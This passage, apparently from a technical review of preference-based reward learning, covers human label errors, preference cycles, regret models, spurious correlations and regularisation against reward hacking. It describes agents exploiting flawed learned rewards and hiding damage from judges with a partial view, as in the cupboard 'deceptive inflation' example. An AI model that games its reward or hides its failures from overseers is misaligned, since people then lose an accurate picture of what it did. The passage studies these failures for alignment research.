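Human labels can contradict a benchmark's reward even more often. Yang and colleagues found that people's preferences contradicted the environment's reward in 60% and 55% of pairs on two datasets in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. When they added errors to simulated labels on the Quadruped tasks, every preference-based method got worse as the error rate approached 50%. They conclude that the quality of the human labels was the main limit on their method's pen results.

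Guessing and random slips wouldn't be expected to produce error rates above 50%. If the excess isn't due to chance, something about the task must have led people to favour the runs with lower reward. They may have been judging a different quality, as the person in Merk and colleagues' drone study may have done. If so, a denoising method that brought these labels closer to the benchmark's reward would remove evidence of what people wanted.

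### When people disagree

The errors discussed so far are departures from one true reward, but there may be no such reward if several people supply the labels. Suppose three people rank three ways for a robot to carry a tray.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fast | Smooth | Quiet |
| Ben | Smooth | Quiet | Fast |
| Cleo | Quiet | Fast | Smooth |

Each person's preferences are consistent, but two out of three people prefer fast to smooth, two out of three prefer smooth to quiet, and two out of three prefer quiet to fast. Political theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. No reward function can reproduce the cycle, because it would have to score fast above smooth, smooth above quiet, and quiet above fast.

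Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same probabilities to show the problem for the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, a two-thirds majority implies a reward difference of log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle therefore add up to 2.08, but for any three rewards they must add up to zero. If all the pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three options the same reward and predicts even odds for each pair, and more labels from the same people wouldn't change this. An agent trained on this reward has no reason to prefer any of the options, although all three people have clear preferences.

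Pooling can also give a misleading result when there is no cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), cited by Dong and colleagues, studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but that the learner can't see, such as who gave it. They showed that fitting one reward to such labels ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

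For example, suppose three people rank A above B above C, while two rank B above C above A. Then 60% prefer A to B, and the same 60% prefer A to C. But B's average share of wins is 70%, compared with 60% for A, because everyone prefers B to C. If the labels cover all three pairs equally, the Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's. If the labels covered only A and B, the fit would put A ahead by 0.4. Whether A or B gets the higher reward therefore depends on whether the dataset includes C, which nobody ranks first.

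Neither answer is simply a mistake, because the majority prefers A but B is nobody's last choice. The rankings don't show how much each person would gain or lose. Before measuring reward recovery from these labels, researchers have to decide how to combine the five people's rewards. Even if the goal is to maximise their average reward, the pooled labels may not identify it, as in the earlier example where two populations had the same choice probabilities.

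Fang and colleagues note that developers often reduce several votes to one majority label, so a three-to-two split looks the same as a unanimous vote. Keeping the 60% share as a soft label avoids this, but the Bradley–Terry model can then represent the disagreement only as a smaller difference in reward.

### Whether a better network helps

Dong and colleagues study how the loss from disagreement depends on the network's representation, the internal features it uses to tell responses apart. They divide the loss beyond the unavoidable minimum into a part from responses that the representation can't distinguish and a part from preferences that no single reward can fit. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second by revealing preference cycles that a coarser one hides.

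In the tray example, suppose the network can't distinguish fast from quiet. On average, smooth wins half its comparisons with that combined group, so no conflict is visible, and all of the extra loss, 0.057 per comparison, comes from the missing distinction. A network that can tell all three apart has the same extra loss, but all of it comes from the cycle.

In experiments on simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot conversations, the first part fell and the second rose as the representation grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. The rise in total loss beyond that size more likely comes from how the rewards were fitted than from the extra detail itself. A network that can make more distinctions can still reproduce the coarser network's rewards, so its best possible loss on the same comparisons can't be higher.

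### Separate rewards for different people

If each label is linked to the person who gave it, the learner can avoid pooling everyone's labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes fitting one reward to each group of users, as a compromise between one reward for everyone and one for each person. The method starts with several groups and fits a reward to each. It then moves each user to the group whose reward best explains their labels, refits the rewards and repeats. Pooling labels within a group makes each reward less sensitive to individual errors, but the method still assumes that members of a group have similar preferences.

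In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) fit a separate reward for each of 12 simulated users, who differed in the speed, energy use or height they preferred for a running or hopping robot. They compared perfect labels with labels containing the kinds of noise used in B-Pref. Satisfaction is the average of the users' true scores for the policies they received.

| Task | Ordinary training, perfect labels | Ordinary training, noisy labels | Their method, noisy labels |
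|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.386 |
| HalfCheetah, speed and energy | 0.215 | 0.220 | 0.344 |
| Hopper, speed | 0.250 | 0.309 | 0.371 |
| Hopper, speed and height | 0.175 | 0.163 | 0.340 |

Label noise had little consistent effect on ordinary training, and noisy labels gave slightly higher scores on two tasks. The proposed method keeps a separate reward for each user but starts training from policies that have learned to satisfy other users. On every task, this method scored higher with noisy labels than ordinary training did with perfect labels. In these experiments, the difficulty of optimising the learned rewards limited user satisfaction more than label errors did.

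## Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A careful judge with one clear goal can still mislead the learner if their choices don't follow from that goal in the way the learner assumes. Nearly all preference-based methods assume that people compare the total reward inside each segment. Knox and colleagues call this the partial-return model, because a segment's return is only part of a whole run's. They propose instead that people compare segments by their regret, which is how far each one departs from the best possible behaviour.

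The partial-return model is the usual Bradley–Terry formula, logistic(R(A) − R(B)), with logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The regret model puts regrets in place of returns, and the segment with less regret is favoured:

$$P_{\text{regret}}(A\succ B)=\operatorname{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A)\big)$$

If actions have certain results, the regret of a segment that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T is

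$$\text{regret}(A)=V^*(s_0)-\big[R(A)+V^*(s_T)\big]$$

where V*(s) is the best return available from state s onwards. This is the regret of one segment, not the policy regret used earlier to score a trained agent.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so its best possible return is −5. A segment of two steps towards the goal has a return of −2 and leaves the agent three steps away, so the best possible total is still −5 and the regret is 0. A segment of two steps directly away from the goal also has a return of −2 but leaves the agent seven steps away, so the best possible total falls to −9 and the regret is 4. Because the two segments have equal returns, the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the segment towards the goal 98% of the time. Knox and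 colleagues "suspect" that readers would choose that segment too, but they report no survey on this example.

The two models agree when actions have deterministic results and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because no reward is left to earn after that. They differ most on short clips from the middle of a run, the kind that robot experiments usually show people.

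They also differ about luck. Where results are uncertain, the regret model uses the average result of each action:

$$\text{regret}(A)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a in state s. If a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of paying 10, buying it loses 0.9 on average. Buying it therefore has a regret of 0.9 even when the ticket wins and the segment's return is 9. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

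Wrong assumptions about how people choose matter when people give the labels, but they can't explain poor recovery in the usual benchmarks, because their simulated teachers are designed to compare returns.

### What regret labels can settle

Knox and colleagues prove that if a judge repeatedly compares every pair of segments of a fixed length by regret, the labels determine the set of best policies. A segment has zero regret only if every action in it is one of the best available, so these segments never lose more than half their comparisons. Any reward that reproduces all the labels must rank the same segments highest, so it has the same best actions in every state. The proof uses only the order of the segments, so it also holds for noiseless labels and doesn't depend on logistic noise.

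Return labels carry no such guarantee, as the free constant and the long detour showed earlier. In another of the paper's counterexamples, an agent can play safe for 0 or take a risk that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. As with the earlier gambles, a noiseless judge who compares returns gives the same labels for both prizes. A judge who compares regret treats winning and losing as equal, since they follow from the same decision. This judge prefers either outcome to playing safe when the prize is 11, but prefers playing safe when it is 9.

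But regret labels contain less information about outcomes than return labels do. In the earlier wet-floor example, a robot stays upright half the time, so rewards of 10 for upright and 0 for fallen have the same average as 5 for each. Regret labels would be identical under both rewards, while return labels would differ. The difference between the rewards matters if the robot later walks on a dry floor. Regret labels can therefore determine the best policy for the original environment without determining what to do in a changed one.

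The theorem also asks a lot of the judge, who has to recognise the best possible behaviour from every state.

### How people chose in a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the run. Each step took away 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to work out, which put the regret model at some disadvantage.

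Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model on unseen labels, using the true reward and adjusting only its scale.

| Model | Average loss on unseen labels |
|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model did better than the partial return model, but neither did well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means that it typically gave the judge's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Answers of "same" may account for some of the remaining loss, since no model can achieve a loss below 0.69 on them.

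A second, more direct test used pairs of drives with the same difference in return. People tended to prefer the drive that left the van better placed than it had started, with a correlation of about 0.3 or higher in both groups of pairs large enough to test. Under the partial-return model, this improvement would not affect preferences when the difference in return is the same.

The researchers also fitted rewards to these labels and computed the best policy for each. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those comparisons, it did worse than random driving.

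In simulations on 100 similar grids, each model learned from labels it had generated itself. The regret model reached near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size, with or without noise, so its advantage doesn't come only from describing people better.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that methods built on partial return work at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. The fitting procedure looks for a number for each step such that the segment totals explain the labels. If the labels come from regret, the numbers that explain them are

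$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

The optimal advantage function measures how much worse an action is than the best action in the same state. It is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. The learner fits this function and then uses it as if it were the reward.

In the task that costs one point per step, the true reward of every step is −1. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 for standing still, and −2 for a step directly away. The two functions are very different, but an agent trained on the advantage still walks straight to the goal, whatever the discount factor. The best actions in each state earn exactly 0 and all others earn less, so a policy can reach the maximum total of 0 only by always choosing a best action.

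When each action has only one possible result, the advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with V* as the potential, so it passes a test that ignores harmless changes to the reward. It can also be easier to learn from, because a learner can tell immediately from each step's value whether the step was good. Across 100 small tasks, a standard learning algorithm improved faster when trained on a function fitted to 100,000 noiseless regret labels than on the true reward.

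Errors in the fit cause the problem. As in the corridor example, comparisons of equal-length segments do not determine an additive constant, so the fitted advantage may be too high or too low by the same amount everywhere. If it is 1.5 too high, standing still earns 0.5 per step, and with no time limit the agent never goes to the goal. In general, if any loop has a positive total fitted advantage, the agent learns to circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, it learns to end the run, even in a task where it should continue.

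Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 simulated runs by using the same fitted function in two ways. They either treated it as a reward and planned ahead, or took the highest-valued action in each state, a choice that adding a constant to the function cannot change. The two methods gave different returns in 75 runs, and the prediction based on loops was right about which would do better in 73 of them.

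The remedy is to let the compared segments continue after a run has ended, with every further step worth 0 by definition. Comparing a van that has arrived with one still driving then helps determine the constant. In the published version of the same paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) say that in tasks of varying length the mistaken assumption works only with this uncommon addition to the data. They found that even then, an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the run often remains.

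The same reasoning may explain why developers typically train a chat assistant to maximise the learned score of its next response, without counting later turns. If the score is a reward, this is short-sighted, because a clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the value of what follows, so choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. Knox and colleagues argue that the score is an advantage, though they ran no experiment on language models.

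### Getting people to follow the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people turn their goals into choices, rather than change the goals or the preference model. They used the same kind of delivery game and again taught everyone its reward.

In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen displayed each segment's return or regret. This is impossible in practice because it requires the true reward, but it shows how much people's choices can be influenced. In the second, ten people per group learned to calculate either return or regret and practised with feedback. In a variant, people trained on the delivery game and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards. The last experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. The neutral wording was "Which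 path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage judging by return, or which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage judging by regret.

The table shows the share of labels that agreed with a noiseless version of each model, first for the neutral group and then for the group that the researchers tried to influence towards that model.

| Intervention | Agreement with return | Agreement with regret |
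|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the quantity worked for both models, as did training people in the same game. The new question worked only for return, and only training on return carried over to a new game. One reason is that the neutral groups already agreed more with regret, which left less room for improvement. Another is that regret took more effort to use. In the two-game experiment, people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and were less confident in their calculations. Yet they rated their agreement with the rule they had been taught at 6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for people trained on return.

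The groups were small, and the statistical tests treated many labels from the same person as independent, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. The neutral groups' preference for regret is more convincing because it appeared in all four experiments and in the 2022 study.

Labels that agreed better with the preference model usually produced better rewards. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted each model to labels from people influenced towards it, the resulting policies were near-optimal more often than with neutral labels. The exception was training people to judge by return in the same game, which made their labels fit the partial-return model much better but led to worse policies. The researchers attribute this to the model's identifiability problems, meaning that labels that follow the model can leave out information the learner needs.

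In a final experiment, each tunnel sent the van to another tunnel at random, so a good decision could have a bad result. Here the researchers distinguished regret from a third model, in which people judge how much a segment actually improved the expected final score. A lucky trip through a tunnel counts in a segment's favour under this model but not under regret. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage the third model, but the question produced a significant shift only towards regret. Small changes in wording can evidently change the labels in unintended ways.

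People in the neutral groups had just learned the delivery game's exact reward, yet they agreed with its returns on only 49% to 55% of pairs. Low agreement with returns is therefore weak evidence that people have a different goal. The drone judge discussed earlier, who agreed with a hand-written reward on 61% of pairs, may not have wanted anything the reward left out. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different tasks and pairs of different difficulty.

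### When no reward fits the choices

Regret and return compete over what the fitted numbers mean, but both can fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Some sets of choices fit no such model, whatever the numbers mean. Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition. For each prompt, there must be a positive number h for every response such that

$$\frac{\text{how often } A \text{ beats } B}{\text{how often } B \text{ beats } A}=\frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

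The reward is then log h. The condition means that odds must multiply along a chain. If people choose A over B at odds of 3 to 1 and B over C at odds of 3 to 1, they must choose A over C at odds of 9 to 1.

They prove that the condition holds whenever the winning responses to a prompt come from one source and the losing responses come independently from another. The fitted reward is then the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency among winners and its frequency among losers. A response twice as common among winners as among losers gets a reward of about 0.69. A developer can meet the condition by using separate generators for good and bad responses. It is likely to fail if someone writes each preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the winner then depends on the loser.

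If the condition fails, fitting still settles on an answer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected cross-entropy loss can be written as

$$L(r)=C+Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(A\succ B)\,\big\|\,P_r(A\succ B)\big)\Big]$$

where ω is the true probability of each choice, P_r is the probability that the reward r implies, and C and Z do not depend on r. To derive this, they group the two possible results of each comparison, which turns the loss into the cross-entropy between two coin flips. Cross-entropy is a fixed amount of randomness plus a KL divergence, and only the divergence depends on the reward. Unlimited data therefore lead to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

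Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a probability of 75%. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit predicts 68%, 68% and 82%. If A and C are almost never compared, the predictions approach 75% for the first two pairs and 90% for the third. The order is right in both cases, but the fitted reward differences depend on how often each pair is compared.

In an experiment with 16 artificial items, Pukdee and colleagues altered the choice probabilities so that no Bradley–Terry model fitted them exactly, but the closest one stayed the same. With 131,072 labels, the learned reward was about as close to its target as with unaltered probabilities (an error of 0.07 against 0.10). But its predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data. This confirms that the fit converges to the closest Bradley–Terry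 model. It doesn't show that a bad fit is harmless, because the researchers chose alterations that left the target reward unchanged.

Labels based on regret can satisfy the Bradley–Terry condition exactly, with the advantage as the score. High accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore cannot show that the learner has found a reward rather than an advantage function.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

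A judge may also apply the assumed rule correctly but be mistaken about what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study judges who see only some of what an agent does and fill in the rest from their beliefs. These judges compare expected returns under those beliefs, while the learner assumes they saw everything.

Suppose a robot puts glasses away and earns a reward of 10 for each intact glass and −10 for each broken one. It can use an open shelf, which the judge sees through a camera, or a cupboard that the camera can't see into. On the shelf, 80% of glasses survive, so the average reward is 6 per glass. In the cupboard, only 60% survive, so the average is 2. But the judge believes 90% of the glasses in the cupboard are intact, and so values the cupboard at 8 per glass.

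Even if the robot's own records include the breakages, the labels imply that a glass broken in the cupboard is worth 8, the same as an intact one. An agent trained on the learned reward uses the cupboard every time and earns 2 instead of 6. More labels only make the learner more certain that the broken glass is worth 8.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite mistake. Suppose 90% of glasses survive in the cupboard, for an average of 8 points each, but the judge believes that half of them break and so values the cupboard at 0. The agent then uses the shelf, giving up 2 points per glass to be seen doing well. Lang and colleagues call this pattern overjustification and the earlier one deceptive inflation, though the agent need not intend to deceive. They prove that when what the judge sees is fully determined by what happened, any policy that is best under the learned reward but not under the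 true one shows at least one of these patterns.

If the learner knew what the judge believed, it could correct for those beliefs. It could read the 8 as a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of −10, and use the shelf labels to check those two values. Lang and colleagues show that knowing the judge's beliefs can remove some or all of the ambiguity, depending on the task. In practice, someone would have to find out what the judge assumes about everything the camera misses.

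### Is a wrong model good enough?

One can accept that the partial-return model is wrong and still defend it, because any model simple enough to use will leave out much of how people choose, and the alternatives have drawbacks too. To apply the regret model, the learner has to re-estimate the best possible behaviour each time the reward changes during fitting. Knox and colleagues made this manageable in 2022 by using a reward that was a weighted sum of known features and working out in advance what a set of policies would lead to. They acknowledge in a follow-up paper that doing the same for language models remains a research problem. The regret model is also far from a full account of human choice, since the neutral groups in the influence experiments departed from it on 27% to 44% of pairs.

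For someone who only wants a policy, the evidence partly supports this defence. With 180 or more labels, both models produced near-optimal driving, and mistaking advantage for reward usually did little damage. But these results come from small grids where the researchers could compute the best policy for each learned reward almost exactly. They also depend on fixing the free constant, which is necessary in many tasks whose length varies.

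The defence is weaker for someone who wants the reward itself. If people judge by regret, the learner recovers a function that includes the consequences of each action in the training environment. If those consequences are uncertain, the function can be wrong once their probabilities change, even if it trained an excellent policy before.

It is weakest when the judge has a partial view. If a model is wrong in no particular direction, the learner may need some extra labels, but the cupboard labels consistently favour the behaviour that hides the damage. Showing the judge the inside of the cupboard would correct them, but a better formula for human choice would not if it still assumed that the judge had seen inside.

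## Misleading correlations and the shift that optimisation causes

A learned reward can be wrong even when the judge sees everything and never makes a mistake. If two features of behaviour usually occur together, the labels may fit a reward based on either one, and an agent trained on the wrong one can reach situations where the two no longer occur together. Tien and colleagues studied this problem under conditions that should have made the true reward easy to recover. They use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has a low error on test data but produces poor behaviour once an agent optimises it.

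They worked mainly with three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers took an agent trained on the true reward and replaced some, all or none of its actions with random ones. This produced 324 runs that ranged from expert to useless. A perfect simulated teacher compared all 52,326 pairs of runs. The reward network's inputs contained everything needed to compute the true reward.

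New agents then trained on the frozen reward for a million steps. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result for these agents, then the result for agents trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 against 0.83 | −42.7 against −5.6 | 45.0 against 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 against 0.99 | −27.4 against 128.9 | 277.2 against 124.0 |
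| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 against 0.97 | −47.2 against 248.4 | 16.6 against 10.3 |

On all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward collected more of that reward than a competent agent does. This shows that the learning algorithm succeeded in optimising the learned reward, so the fault lies in the reward and not in the agent's training.

HalfCheetah, the running robot, is an example of a training failure. With the largest dataset, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 191 on that reward, while the agent trained on the true reward scored 816 on it. The learned reward therefore ranked the better runner higher, but the algorithm failed to find that behaviour. Tien and colleagues attribute this exception to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

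### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

In Reacher, the true reward is minus the distance from the tip to the target, with a penalty for large torques. The reward network also received the joint speeds. In the training runs, high speeds coincided slightly more often with high rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The agent learned to fold its arm and spin very fast, a behaviour that appeared in none of the training runs.

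A small weight can do this much damage because optimisation can push the agent outside the range of the training data. Suppose speeds in the training runs differ by at most 2 and the distance part of the reward differs by up to 5. A weight of 0.1 on speed then changes a step's reward by at most 0.2, so it rarely changes which of two runs ranks higher and hardly affects test accuracy. But an agent that spins at a speed of 100 gets a reward of 10 per step from speed alone, twice as much as it could gain by reaching the target.

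In Feeding, the network misused a feature that does matter. It should have rewarded a small distance between spoon and mouth, but it rewarded a low signed difference, which falls as the spoon approaches from the front and keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. Almost all the training runs stayed in front of the patient, where the two quantities agree, so the agent learned to move the spoon towards the back of the head and even behind it.

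The reward learned for the scratching robot had a similar error with signed differences. It also gave too much weight to the actions of two joints, and the agent turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

More comparisons of the same kind helped only in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. The success rate in Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, the success rate rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The number of comparisons also overstates the variety of the data, since all 52,326 came from 324 runs.

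### What made the learned rewards better or worse

Much of the trouble in Reacher came from inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. As Tien and colleagues removed these inputs, the agent's performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed, while accuracy on unseen comparisons rose only slightly. Removing irrelevant inputs generally helped on other tasks too, but not in Feeding, where the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant information that the network needs as an input.

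Larger networks did not reliably help. Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the full 52,326 comparisons. In Reacher, performance first rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks did worse.

The researchers also replaced the perfect teacher with versions of four imperfect teachers from B-Pref: the stochastic teacher, which follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and the short-sighted, skipping and mistaken teachers. The agents did much worse, but test accuracy stayed high. Rewards fitted to the Bradley–Terry and skipping teachers were at least as accurate on test data as those fitted to the perfect teacher. In the datasets for which the researchers report an error rate, the Bradley–Terry teacher mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs.

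The harm from skipping is surprising because Lee and colleagues found that it did little damage in B-Pref. The results may differ because B-Pref's agents receive new comparisons as they learn. In a fixed dataset, skipping permanently removes the comparisons between bad runs, and with them much of the evidence about which bad behaviour is worse.

EPIC distances from the true reward in Feeding help to locate the errors.

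| Steps used for the comparison | Reward from perfect labels | Reward from Bradley–Terry labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| Runs of the optimised agents | 0.130 | 0.164 |

The ranking reverses because fitting constrains a reward only on the steps in the training runs. Noise may even have helped on those steps, since the frequency of mistakes shows how close two returns are. An optimised agent favours steps with a high learned reward, including steps whose learned reward is too high, so its runs contain more of the reward's errors. The gaps are small and each figure averages three fits, but the larger networks showed the same pattern. In one comparison, a large network was closer to the true reward than a small one on the training runs (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on the optimised agents' runs (0.707 against 0.598).

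Hiding relevant information lowered success more. When the reward network for the Feeding task received information about the spoon but not the food, the agent carried the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded 4% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time, so the reward network needed the food information even though the agent could do the task without it. The reward network with full information led to 97% success in this test, compared with 60% in the main experiment, so the two setups evidently differed.

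In Itch Scratching, no combination of clean labels, full information, more data, a larger network and fewer irrelevant inputs produced an agent that could scratch. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the measurements for this rule but didn't learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input called "scratched", which indicates whether the rule is satisfied. They suspect that the network settles on simple correlations that hold throughout a run before it finds a rule that depends on several conditions.

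### How rarely the data separate two features

Two features can share the credit for a preference whenever they point to the same answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, calculate how often this happens. They assume that the differences between two responses on two features follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features with no negative weights. If both features favour the same response, every such reward predicts the same noiseless label. Only pairs on which the features disagree can help to determine the weights, and the share of these pairs is

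$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

This is 50% for unrelated features, 30% at a correlation of 0.6, 14% at 0.9 and 4.5% at 0.99.

Suppose the true reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, while the learned reward depends only on its length. If the correlation between correctness and length is 0.9, the learned reward ranks 86% of unseen pairs correctly. If training then produces responses for which the correlation is −0.9, the learned reward's accuracy falls to 14%, even though the true and learned rewards are unchanged.

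Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on UltraFeedback, which has separate scores for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They drew training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two features, and trained the reward model only on the text and the labels. They used two test sets, one with the same correlation as the training set and one containing only pairs on which the features disagreed.

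| Training correlation | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation barely affects accuracy on the ordinary test, but it lowers accuracy on the separating pairs by nearly 7 points. Those pairs are harder even at zero correlation, probably because their feature differences partly cancel and leave a smaller difference in reward. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so this is a realistic problem.

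Optimisation then makes the rare pairs important. An agent raises its learned reward through whichever feature is easiest to increase, and writing a longer answer may be easier than writing a better one. The agent therefore favours unfamiliar behaviour that the learned reward overrates. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift caused by the policy, and evaluates a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces rather than by its error on the original data. The rise and fall of true reward in Gao and colleagues' optimisation curves fits this explanation.

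### What a low average error guarantees

Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough test error guarantees low policy regret, but that any fixed error can still allow a large regret. Both results depend on how much weight the data give to each possible step.

Suppose every step has a weight of at least m and the average error is ε. No single step can then have an error above ε/m, because that step alone would push the average above ε. Errors of this size can change a policy's discounted return by at most ε/(m(1 − γ)), so choosing the best policy under the learned reward loses at most

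$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{m(1-\gamma)}$$

The guarantee holds only if every possible step has some weight, and it weakens as the smallest weight, m, falls. With a million possible steps, m is at most one in a million, so ε must be tiny for the bound to be useful.

The opposite result uses a bad policy whose steps together have very little weight in the data. A reward can be far too high on those steps and exactly right everywhere else, and its average error will still be small. For example, if the delivery robot's route 10 makes up 0.1% of the data, overrating it by 20 adds only 0.02 to the average error, yet the robot loses 9 an hour. The theorem proves only that such rewards exist. Experiments such as those on Reacher and Feeding provide evidence that ordinary fitting finds them.

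### Keeping the agent close to the data

An obvious response is to penalise the agent for leaving the behaviour on which the reward was accurate. Language-model training commonly subtracts a multiple λ of the KL divergence from a starting policy. If that policy takes action a with probability π₀(a), the best penalised policy takes it with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\lambda}$$

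where r̂ is the learned reward. Suppose the delivery robot starts by taking route 10 on 1% of trips and each of the other nine routes on 11%, for an average true reward of 4.95. With λ = 1, the penalised robot still takes route 10 almost every time and earns about 0. With λ = 10, it takes route 10 on about 4% of trips and earns 5.4. The stronger penalty prevents the disaster but also keeps the robot far from the 9 it could have earned. Fluri and colleagues prove that large regret remains possible with this kind of regularisation too.

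Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give conditions under which regularisation does guarantee an improvement. They assume that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the steps that a base policy takes. They speak of reward hacking when optimising the learned reward leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. Their preferred penalty is the χ² divergence between the steps that the new policy takes and those of the base policy:

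$$\chi^2=\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}-1$$

where p and q are the probabilities of step x under the new and base policies. If the robot switches entirely to route 10, the KL divergence is 4.6 but χ² is 99, so this measure reacts much more strongly to steps that the base policy rarely takes.

To see why χ² is the natural measure, divide the learned reward into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. The agent's gain on the remainder is worthless, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that gain in terms of χ². With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, this gives

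$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big[\text{learned gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\,\Big]$$

For the robot, r is 0.75. If it always takes route 10, its learned reward rises by 5.0 standard deviations, but the bound allows its true reward to fall by as much as 2.05, and it actually falls by 1.89. If it always takes route 9, its true reward improves, although the bound still allows a loss. Requiring this kind of guarantee therefore protects the agent, but also rules out some good changes that take it too far from the base policy.

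Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising changes in the steps an agent takes prevented reward hacking while still improving on the base policy. They tested this in traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin treatment, a gridworld and language-model training. It generally worked better than penalising changes in the agent's action probabilities, which ignores where those actions lead.

The penalty that Tien and colleagues tried on Reacher instead made performance worse at every strength from 0.01 to 10. They trained a network to distinguish steps in the reward's training data from steps taken by an optimised agent, and used its output to estimate how far the new agent had moved from the data. They did not update this network while the new agent trained, so the agent could find behaviour that the network wrongly scored as similar to the training data. Laidlaw and colleagues also estimated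 their penalty with a network, so a learned penalty can work in some settings.

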